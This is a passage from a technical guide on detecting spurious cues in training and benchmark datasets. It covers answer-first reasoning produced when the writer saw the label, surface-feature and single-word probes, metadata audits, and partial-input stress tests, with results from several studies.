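Early answers are a particular risk when the writer has already seen the decision. Builders often generate reasoning with a language model and keep the texts that reach the correct answer. When the model can't solve a problem, they commonly show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. *SkillFactory* (2025) did this for questions too hard for its model. It instructed the model never to mention this hint and discarded any response that contained the word "hint". A response can pass that filter and still open with the answer. It will also pass a check for correctness, because the prompt had included the correct answer.

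Lee and colleagues tested whether such reasoning is as good for training as reasoning written without the answer. They used two prompts to have Qwen3-8B generate reasoning for the same mathematics problems. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only texts with a correct final answer, and used the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced such a text. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with identical settings, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

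The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The losses come from unrounded scores.

| Test | Trained with answer hidden | Trained with answer shown | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so the first set left its score unchanged and the second lowered it substantially. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it fell by about 20 points on the hardest two. The model trained on the second set also failed to finish more often, giving no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model.

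Showing the answer raised the answer-first rate from 26.6% to 47.4% and moved the median answer position from 0.59 to 0.30. It also shortened the reasoning by about 5,800 characters on average, which could have explained the loss. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-hidden text to the length of its answer-shown counterpart, keeping the correct answer, and trained a model on the shortened texts. The model scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

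The instruction mattered far more than whether the model saw the answer. The researchers kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the answer-first rate was 36.0% and the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two neutral instructions that did not ask for reasoning towards the answer, the losses were 1.3 and 0.7 points. Those two runs used a slightly different training set-up, in which a model trained on answer-hidden reasoning scored 96.2%, so the true losses may be nearer two points. These results give testers a reason to ask for the builder's exact prompt, as well as whether the writer saw the label.

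Lee and colleagues next divided the 935 answer-shown texts by where the answer appeared. The early group had 438 texts with the answer in the first fifth. The late group had the other 497, which gave the answer later or, in 11 cases, never. They trained one model on each group and, in case the groups differed in difficulty, another on the answer-hidden texts for the same problems. In the first run, the early-group model scored 64.2% on MATH-500, 29.8 points below its answer-hidden counterpart (94.0%). The late-group model scored 86.2%, 8.6 points below its counterpart (94.8%). Over three runs, the gap was on average 16.9 points larger for the early group than for the late group.

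Deleting the line in which each early text first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. This is strong evidence that the early statement itself causes much of the harm. But the late texts also lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, so a dataset with a low answer-first rate can still contain damaging reasoning.

A high rate doesn't prove damage either. On early-group problems, 48.9% of the answer-hidden texts were also answer-first, compared with 6.0% on late-group problems. Some problems lead a writer to the answer sooner. Yet the model trained on the answer-hidden texts for the early group scored 94.0%, close to its original level. An early answer seems to be harmful mainly when the writer was working towards a known conclusion, and without a baseline the rate can't show whether that happened.

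Models whose answer-first rate rose further above that baseline tended to lose more points. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other models, and the losses ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The correlation between loss and rise was 0.96, although with only eight models the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues left out a ninth model, which had the largest rise, because it collapsed after either kind of training.

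Real datasets often mix reasoning written with the answer shown and reasoning written with it hidden, because builders show the answer only on problems the model has failed to solve. In a replication of this method, 45.8% of the texts came from prompts that showed the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2% after training on the mixture and 95.2% after training on the answer-hidden texts alone. Adding the answer-shown texts lowered the score even though they covered problems the model had not been able to solve.

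### Whether the harm extends to choices between fixed options

The damage did not appear on multiple-choice tests. On 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the model trained with the answer hidden scored 37.6% and the one trained with the answer shown scored 40.2%. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. Both differences were within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the format, in which a model selects an option and has to derive little.

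The experiment doesn't show that early answers are harmless in decision datasets, even though most of those also ask for a choice between fixed options. All of these models had trained on mathematical reasoning. Lee and colleagues didn't train any model on answer-shown reasoning about multiple-choice questions and then test it on more of them. When they trained and tested models on code, they did find the effect, with losses of 9 to 10 points.

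The size of the harm is therefore unknown for choice-type decision data, but it may depend on how many steps the decision takes. Recognising an expired policy takes one step, but finding a conflict between a message and a long account record may take several, and a model that has already written "approve" can skip them.

### The calculation for the account dataset

A tester runs a model judge on the account dataset and finds that 456 of the 1,200 reasoning texts state the decision in their first fifth, an answer-first rate of 38%.

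This can be converted into the score of a probe that reads only the first fifth of each text. The probe copies the stated decision in 456 cases and guesses in the other 744, where it will be right about half the time because the labels are balanced. Its expected accuracy is

0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.69,

or 828 correct cases out of 1,200, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The result depends on how many of the judge's detections are correct. If a third of the 456 were false alarms, as in the law school puzzles, only 304 early statements would remain and the accuracy would be 0.63. But the accuracy could also be higher than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the other 744 openings reveal nothing. An opening such as "Although the name matches" hints at escalation without stating it, and a classifier trained on the openings could learn from such hints. The tester should therefore train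 one too, with the same cross-validation as for any other probe.

The tester could interpret the 38% by asking new writers to write reasoning for 100 of the cases without seeing the labels. If about 38 of their texts also stated the decision in the first fifth, the early answers would probably reflect how people write up such requests. A much lower number would suggest that the original writers knew the decision, and the builder could then regenerate the reasoning without showing the answer. Either way, a model trained on the existing texts would be given the decision before the argument in more than a third of them.

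## Testing whether simple features predict the decision

The easiest test checks whether features that a short program can count or look up, such as the number of words, predict the label without any information about what the case means. If they do, and none of them is a reason for the decision, the dataset contains a cue.

### The procedure

The tester starts by listing features that should not affect the decision. In the text, these usually include length, negation ("no", "never") and hedging ("probably", "might"). In the metadata, they include source, date and author. To identify such features, the tester can ask whether a feature reflects how someone captured or selected an item, or its context, instead of the item's quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this criterion when checking 42 prediction tasks based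 on human preferences.

The list of simple features to test should also include traces of how someone prepared the file. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of loan default datasets, automatically checks for a link between row order and label, and for categories that consist almost entirely of defaults. It also rejects any numeric column that alone has an AUC above 0.95 or below 0.05, since a ranking that is nearly always backwards is as informative as one that is nearly always right. One dataset it excluded, HMEQ, had formatting and missing-value patterns that separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.953. A limit of 0.95 catches leaks but would miss most of the cues in this section.

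The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate every feature for every case without looking at the label.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from the features.
3. Cross-validate it, keeping pairs and other related cases in the same fold.
4. Shuffle the labels, repeat steps 2 and 3, and do this many times.
5. Remove one feature or group of features at a time to see which ones matter.

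The shuffled runs show what scores the procedure produces when the features carry no information about the labels. In paired data, the tester should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that each pair still has one of each label. If *k* of *B* shuffled runs score at least as high as the run with the real labels, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

A tester can also plant a cue to check that the program can find it. Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of positively labeled jokes and 15% of negatively labeled ones, and their checks detected it. In a balanced dataset, a mark with these frequencies has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.15)/2 = 0.70. If a probe that includes the mark as a feature scores much lower than this, the program probably has a bug.

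### Six features on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each question with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues tested 790 such pairs with SURFACE6, a set of six features calculated from the answer alone:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the number of negations
- the rate of hedging phrases
- the number of words
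- the average word length
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

A logistic regression on these features, without the questions as input, classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly in five-fold cross-validation, with an AUC of 0.715. When the researchers swapped labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, and none of 10,000 shuffled runs reached 0.715.

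| Features used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.689 | 0.715 |
| Without the negation count | 0.625 | 0.641 |
| Without the opening negation | 0.689 | 0.714 |
| Without either negation feature | 0.582 | 0.592 |
| Without hedging | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| Without the number of words | 0.684 | 0.709 |
| Without average word length | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| Without the ratio of different words | 0.689 | 0.718 |

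Negation is the main cue. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the opening negation alone barely changed the scores, but that doesn't show it is harmless, because the negation count includes the same words and the classifier could still use them. Related features should therefore be removed together as well as one at a time.

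### The same features on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues then ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks. The table shows eight of them, with TruthfulQA for comparison.

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Accuracy | AUC | 95% interval for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 20,000 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.970–0.975 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 20,000 | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.816–0.826 |
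| TruthfulQA | Telling true answers from false | 1,580 | 0.689 | 0.715 | 0.688–0.738 |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | 6,692 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.628–0.655 |
| SNLI | Language inference | 6,607 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.578–0.605 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 13,332 | 0.548 | 0.578 | 0.568–0.587 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 2,000 | 0.750 | 0.542 | 0.529–0.554 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 3,676 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.501–0.515 |
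| RTE | Language inference | 277 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.435–0.571 |

A probe can nearly solve HaluEval QA using answer length. Wrong answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for right answers. Removing the word count and the two other features that describe an answer's length and regularity lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.544. HaluBench, another benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and kept the original labels. On those examples, the six features gave an AUC of 0.971, although the probe saw neither the question nor the source text. Length was only part of the problem in MedHallu, where word count alone gave an AUC of 0.710.

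Namjoo and colleagues credit *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) with first documenting the length cue in HaluEval. That study also tested two language models on questions from three other datasets, where simple statistics on answer length often predicted errors as well as specialised detection methods did. Some of the link between length and error may therefore be real, but the nearly fivefold difference in average length in HaluEval more likely comes from how the builder produced the two kinds of answer. Either way, a high score on such data isn't evidence that a detector checks facts unless it beats the score from word count alone.

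The results at the bottom of the table show why a tester needs the interval as well as the score. PIQA's AUC of 0.509 differs significantly from the result with shuffled labels (*p* = 0.021), but it is too small to help a model much. RTE has a lower AUC, but with only 277 texts, the true value could be as high as 0.57. Always guessing the most common label in OpenBookQA would be right about 75% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% on that dataset is not alarming.

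A low score rules out only the features that were tested. SNLI's AUC was 0.591, but the hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier, which used all the words, labeled about two-thirds of its items correctly. Namjoo and colleagues chose their features with TruthfulQA in mind, so other datasets may have cues that SURFACE6 doesn't measure.

### Whether negation is a fair sign of truth

TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions, and the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. For example, the correct answer to whether ostriches bury their heads in the sand is no. So negation could be a legitimate part of a true answer rather than a defect in the dataset.

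Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate here, but reply that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through the form of its answers. A tester who finds the objection persuasive can leave out both negation features. The AUC is then 0.592, well above the shuffled average of 0.498, so a smaller cue remains that the objection doesn't explain.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to separate the two kinds of feature. They define two probabilities:

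- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if someone replaced the feature in a case that has both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a case with a different label would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because changing the name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. In language inference, "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A model should ignore the director's name, but it has to interpret "not" together with the words around it.

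Many answers in TruthfulQA need negation to be true. "Ostriches do not bury their heads in sand" becomes false without the "not". But adding a negation can equally make a true statement false, so a model that counts negations without working out what they deny has not judged whether the answer is true. The need for negation therefore justifies using it to understand an answer, but not treating it as evidence of truth.

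A tester can check whether a model misuses a director's name by deleting the name, since any change in the decision is an error. This check doesn't work for a necessary feature such as "not", because deleting it often should change the decision. The tester instead needs counter-cue cases, such as false answers that contain negations.

Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 such pairs with the help of a language model. The false answers were longer, opened with a negation and included a hedge, while the true answers were short, plain statements. The six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA got every pair wrong. This was almost inevitable given how the researchers wrote the pairs, but it confirms that the features don't identify truth. On another 131 pairs about neutral topics, written without instructions to favour either style, the classifier got 59.5% right. With so few pairs, its true accuracy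 could be from about 51% to 68%.

The way counter-cue cases are written can change the result. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a version of RoBERTa relied on word overlap, the tendency of an entailed sentence to repeat the premise's words. They used sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The model got 93.6% right on pairs taken from MultiNLI but 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a dataset written to test for reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also required grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, so reliance on overlap probably doesn't explain all the errors.

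### Testing one word at a time

A long list of features can still omit the word that matters. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that a program can run on every word in a dataset. They assume that in a language understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, for example, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. The test measures how far a word departs from this assumption:

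*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases that contain the word, *p* is the share of those cases with a given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. With two equally common labels, *p*₀ is 0.5. The denominator is the standard error of *p*, so *z* is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected one.

In the account dataset, the word "urgent" appears in 180 messages, of which 135 have the label escalate. The share is 135/180 = 0.75, so

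*z* = (0.75 − 0.5) / √(0.25/180) = 6.7.

A word chosen in advance would almost never have a value this large by chance. A tester who checks every word needs a stricter cut-off, because a few words will have high values by chance.

The *z* value measures the strength of the evidence for a link, but not how much the link helps a model. The odds ratio measures how strong the link is. Messages with "urgent" have escalation odds of 135 to 45, or 3. The other 1,020 messages include 465 escalate cases and 555 approve cases, so their odds are 0.84. The odds ratio is 3/0.84, or 3.6.

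The most practical measure is the accuracy of a rule that uses only this word. A rule that escalates every message containing "urgent" and approves the rest gets 135 escalate cases and 555 approve cases right. That is 690 of 1,200, or 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the two labels are equally common, this accuracy is

½ + (*a* − *b*)/*N*,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of cases with the word that have each label, *a* being the larger, and *N* is the size of the dataset. Even if all 180 messages with "urgent" had been escalate cases, the rule would have scored only 65%, because the word is absent from most messages.

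These figures assume that the 180 messages are independent. If they were 18 messages with ten rewordings each, it would be safer to use *n* = 18, and *z* would be only 2.1. The tester should also check whether "urgent" still predicts escalation within each template or type of request. If most of the messages containing "urgent" come from one template that is usually labelled "escalate", the template is the underlying cue, and removing the word would not remove that cue.

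### What the test finds that a ranking misses

Earlier researchers often used pointwise mutual information to rank words by how strongly they predicted a label. When the labels are balanced, this is the same as ranking by *p*, which puts very rare words at the top. A word that appears in two messages, both labelled escalate, has *p* = 1 and would rank above "urgent", but its *z* is only 1.4. Researchers therefore had to choose an arbitrary minimum count, whereas *z* accounts for frequency.

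Another option is to weight the ranking by frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses the logarithm of the number of times a phrase and a label occur together as the weight. In SNLI, the method's 15 top two-word phrases for contradiction all had that label more than 85% of the time. Such a ranking helps find strong cues to inspect, but unlike *z*, it doesn't test whether a link is due to chance.

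Gardner and colleagues ran their test on all 28,000 words in SNLI, with *p*₀ = ⅓ because the dataset has three labels. They found far more cues than a ranking would suggest, including very common words with only a slight bias toward one label. The two strongest cues for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

Models seem to learn these mild cues too. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as one of the two sentences and left the other blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the differences may not be the same in complete sentences.

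Collecting more data in the same way does not remove a cue. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model in which a writer starts with unbiased cases but rejects a share *r* of those that combine a certain word with one label, and draws a replacement each time. Among the remaining cases with the word, the other label's share is

*p* = 1/(2 − *r*).

A share of 0.75, as for "urgent", corresponds to *r* = ⅔, as if the builder had thrown away two of every three approve messages that contained the word. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so adding more cases raises *z* but leaves *p* at about 0.75. If the dataset doubled and "urgent" appeared in 360 messages, *z* would rise from 6.7 to 9.5. A very large dataset can therefore have many words with a high *z* but little practical effect, so the accuracy of the one-word rule should be reported too.

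### Replies to the single-word assumption

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disputes the assumption that no word should predict the label, arguing that words correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances, even when data collection is unbiased. In an invented set of restaurant reviews, single words carry no information about a reviewer's opinion only if negated phrases are as common as plain ones in both positive and negative reviews, an exact balance that is unlikely in real language.

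Eisenstein also argues that correlations differ in importance. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the opinion unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is a cue in the sense used here, and the *z* value cannot distinguish between the two. A word can also have a *z* of zero and still affect the correct label in every sentence where it appears. Someone who understands the task therefore has to decide which correlations are defects.

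Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether removing single-word links would be enough. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every *z* is zero. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". A builder could also balance word pairs, then longer combinations, but balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth learning, such as the one between receiving a gift and being happy.

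The assumption is easier to defend for the account dataset than for language in general. The rule depends on a conflict between the message and the record, so no word in the message should settle the decision alone. Adding or deleting "urgent", for example, doesn't change whether there is a conflict. If fraudsters do press for quick action and the company wants staff to consider that, it should add urgency to the rule. Under the present rule, "urgent" is a cue, and a model that relies on it will escalate honest customers who are in a hurry and approve fraudsters who are not.

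### Scoring metadata by utility and detectability

Some features, such as the date or source of a case, are in the metadata but not in the text. A model that isn't shown the metadata can use these features only if it can infer them from what it does see. In EmoPrefer, for example, the judges were not told which system had written each description, but the writing style revealed it.

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called G-AUDIT that measures an attribute's utility and detectability. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label. Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute is a serious risk only when both are high.

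Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. With two equally common labels, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. Knowing whether "urgent" is present reduces the uncertainty to 0.967 bits, so the utility of that attribute is 0.033 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts utility for chance and for the number of categories, because an attribute with many values can seem informative by chance.

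Detectability is the mutual information between the attribute's actual values and the values a model predicts from the input. The tester trains this model with cross-validation so that every case gets a held-out prediction.

The calculation changes if the label came first, as when crowd workers write a sentence to fit a given label. A model might then predict the attribute just by recognising the label. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate model on each label's cases. They don't do so when the label depends on the input, because looking only at cases with the same label can create false links. For example, if both injury and disease can cause death, then among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are unrelated in the whole population.

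G-AUDIT was applied to a set of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, each labelled malignant or benign. Pictures with missing attributes were left out.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

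The year and the image's original dimensions were the most suspicious attributes, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera the image came from. Both were easy to detect even after the researchers resized every image to the same size. Age was moderately useful for predicting the label but hard to detect. Skin colour was easier to detect but did not help predict the label in this dataset.

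The method also works on text. Drenkow and colleagues used it on 5,201 short passages from medical records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the attribute with the highest utility.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own, and Drenkow and colleagues warn against comparing them between datasets or applying a standard cut-off. They suggest an additional experiment to estimate the possible damage:

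1. Add an artificial mark to the training cases that is easy to detect, and vary how often it agrees with the label.
2. Train a model on each version.
3. Test each model on cases where the mark always points to the wrong label, and on cases where it has the same relationship with the label as in training.
4. Find the version in which the mark's utility matches that of the real attribute, and read off the difference in AUC.

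For the suspicious attributes in the skin data, the difference was about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because the mark is easier to detect than most real attributes and the test completely reverses its link with the label. A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a defect. Age can be a valid reason to suspect cancer, for example, so a doctor would have to decide whether a model should use it.

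## Withholding or swapping the evidence

A list of features covers only the cues its author thought of. A language model trained on the raw text can learn any pattern that predicts the label, including word combinations nobody would list. If the tester hides the evidence and the model still predicts the decisions, the remaining text contains cues to them. The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 worked this way, but testers can now train much stronger models.

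Withholding the evidence shows whether a model could decide cases correctly without it. To find out whether a model uses the evidence when it has it, the tester can replace each case's evidence with another case's and see whether accuracy falls.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Test-set Stress-Test, a partial-input probe for benchmarks about pictures and videos. The probe withholds the picture or video, which is the evidence, and uses only the question and any answer options. The tester runs a five-fold cross-validation. For each fold, the tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of a language model on the text and correct answers from the other four folds, then has it answer the held-out questions. The tester averages the five scores and subtracts the same model's score without fine-tuning.

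The subtraction separates what the model learned by training on the other questions from what it had learned before. A model may already have learned how tall refrigerators usually are, but it can learn only by training on VSI-Bench that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2.

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B. Its score on a multiple-choice question was the probability it gave to the correct option, and on numerical questions it got partial credit for close answers. The table gives average scores out of 100, with gains calculated before rounding.

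| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use templates. Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer. Books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that included them, and bookcases in none of their 42.

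MMStar served as a control because its builders selected questions that need the picture. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to the 25 expected from guessing. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions. A tester who only prompted the untrained model would have judged the two benchmarks equally sound.

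Models can pick up the same cues from ordinary training data. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points when it was shown the video and by 18.8 points when it wasn't. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it outscored all the leading models they compared it with, even though those models saw the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

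The size of the gain depends partly on how the tester runs the probe. Brown and colleagues assigned questions to folds at random, so questions about the same scene could appear in both training and test. Keeping each scene in a single fold lowered the VSI-Bench gain from 17.9 to 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, the gain varied from about 13 to 18 points across reruns and fold assignments, so one run is not enough for a precise figure.

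### Separating cues from prior knowledge

MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, shows why the subtraction is necessary. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, but training on the other folds lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 0.7 points. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without the pictures comes mostly from what models already know. MMMU may still have learnable cues, because training raised the score by 5.4 points when they counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities.

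Names can let a model draw on prior knowledge. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) gave a model 286 gene-disease pairs, each with a file of genetic evidence, and asked it to predict whether a drug programme that had completed phase 2 trials would go further.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and file | 78.3% |
| File, with codes in place of names | 53.1% |
| Names without the file | 83.6% |

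Always choosing the more common outcome would have scored 52.1%. When Brilli and Georgila prompted the model to recall the recorded outcomes instead of predicting them, its answers were almost the same, which suggests that it had memorized many of the outcomes. Replacing names with codes is therefore a useful extra test for cases taken from public records. But it can remove useful information, so the fall in accuracy may overstate how much the model relied on recall.

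The subtraction works only if the untrained model is scored fairly. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers the score expected from guessing. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, because the gain would have included learning the answer format.

Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without the pictures. It did worse on all three when the prompt mentioned the missing picture and told it to guess than when the prompt didn't mention that the picture was missing. An instruction to guess could therefore lower the untrained score and make the gain look larger than it is. The tester should try both prompts and subtract the higher untrained score.

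### Choosing what to withhold

Which evidence to withhold depends on what the decision should require. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined datasets for identifying which step in an AI agent's work caused it to fail. Finding that step should involve comparing it with the others. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, and the mistake is clear only from an earlier step, which shows that the book isn't there. Xu and Gao therefore trained a simple word-based classifier to score each step on its own, and took the highest-scoring step as the classifier's answer.

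The classifier found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of the first agent's runs. The builders created these failures by inserting an error into each run, which seems to have left recognisable wording in the agent's reasoning. When Xu and Gao hid the reasoning, the classifier's accuracy fell to 21.2% for the first agent and 72.1% for the second. Hiding different parts of a run in turn can help a tester locate a cue.

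Another dataset in the same study mixed inserted errors with ones that agents had made naturally. A classifier that read one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. The two kinds came partly from different subjects, which may explain some of the gap. Still, scoring cases separately by how the builder made them is worthwhile.

For the account dataset, the tester would train one probe on the messages alone and another on the records alone.

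### Predicting the answer from the options alone

In multiple-choice data, the tester can hide the question and keep only the options. In a preference dataset, the tester can similarly hide the prompt and keep only the two responses.

TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version gave each question one true answer and several false ones. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many answers were paraphrases of others, so a model that saw them all could look for the odd one out. The benchmark's authors later released the current two-answer version, which prevents this.

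Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the new version's options without the questions. The model picked the true answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The six simple features described earlier had an AUC of 0.715 on this version. That measure can be roughly compared with the model's accuracy, so the model probably found cues that the features didn't capture.

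Chandak and colleagues ran the same probe on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, new version | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, using a language model to write the extra wrong answers. Guessing became less successful, but the probe did slightly better than on MMLU. The added options may differ in style from the correct ones, like the rejected responses in some preference datasets, which come from a different model.

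A tester can also miss a lot by prompting a model instead of training it. Given only MMLU-Pro's answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of the older benchmark HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. But the trained probe did better on GoldenSwag, scoring 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

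Success without the question doesn't always indicate a defect. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks and read some of the reasoning the models wrote. The models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On a set of school science questions, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it didn't.

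These texts passed three standard checks, but written reasoning may still not show what determined an answer. The argument is also weaker for a probe trained on the dataset, because it may have learned the dataset's quirks. But the same ambiguity can arise in a decision dataset. A customer might write, "My postcode won't match because I've just moved." This message reveals the conflict, so a probe's prediction of escalate is a reasonable inference.

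The tester should therefore read the cases that the probe gets right most confidently. These are easy to find because the Stress-Test gives every case its own held-out score. Brown and colleagues also use these scores to choose which questions to remove, in a method called Iterative Bias Pruning.

### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A probe can fail because it is too weak to find the cue. For two equally common labels, the best accuracy that any probe could get from the messages alone is

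½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |P(*x* | escalate) − P(*x* | approve)|.

The sum runs over every possible message *x*, and P(*x* | escalate) is the probability of that message among escalated cases. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if each message has the same probability under both labels and 1 if no message can occur under both. Nobody knows these probabilities for real text, so any one classifier gives only a lower bound on how well the visible text separates right answers from wrong ones, as Chandak and colleagues point out.

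Even a perfect partial-input probe can miss a cue that depends on the withheld input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each of the two sentences in SNLI examples. Every code word appeared equally often with each label, but each pair of code words identified one label. A model could therefore get every answer right from the code words if it read both sentences, but could learn nothing from them if it read only one.

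The same thing could happen in the account dataset if messages and records each used one of two date formats.

| Date format in the message | Date format in the record | Approve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day first | Day first | 300 | 0 |
| Month first | Month first | 300 | 0 |
| Day first | Month first | 0 | 300 |
| Month first | Day first | 0 | 300 |

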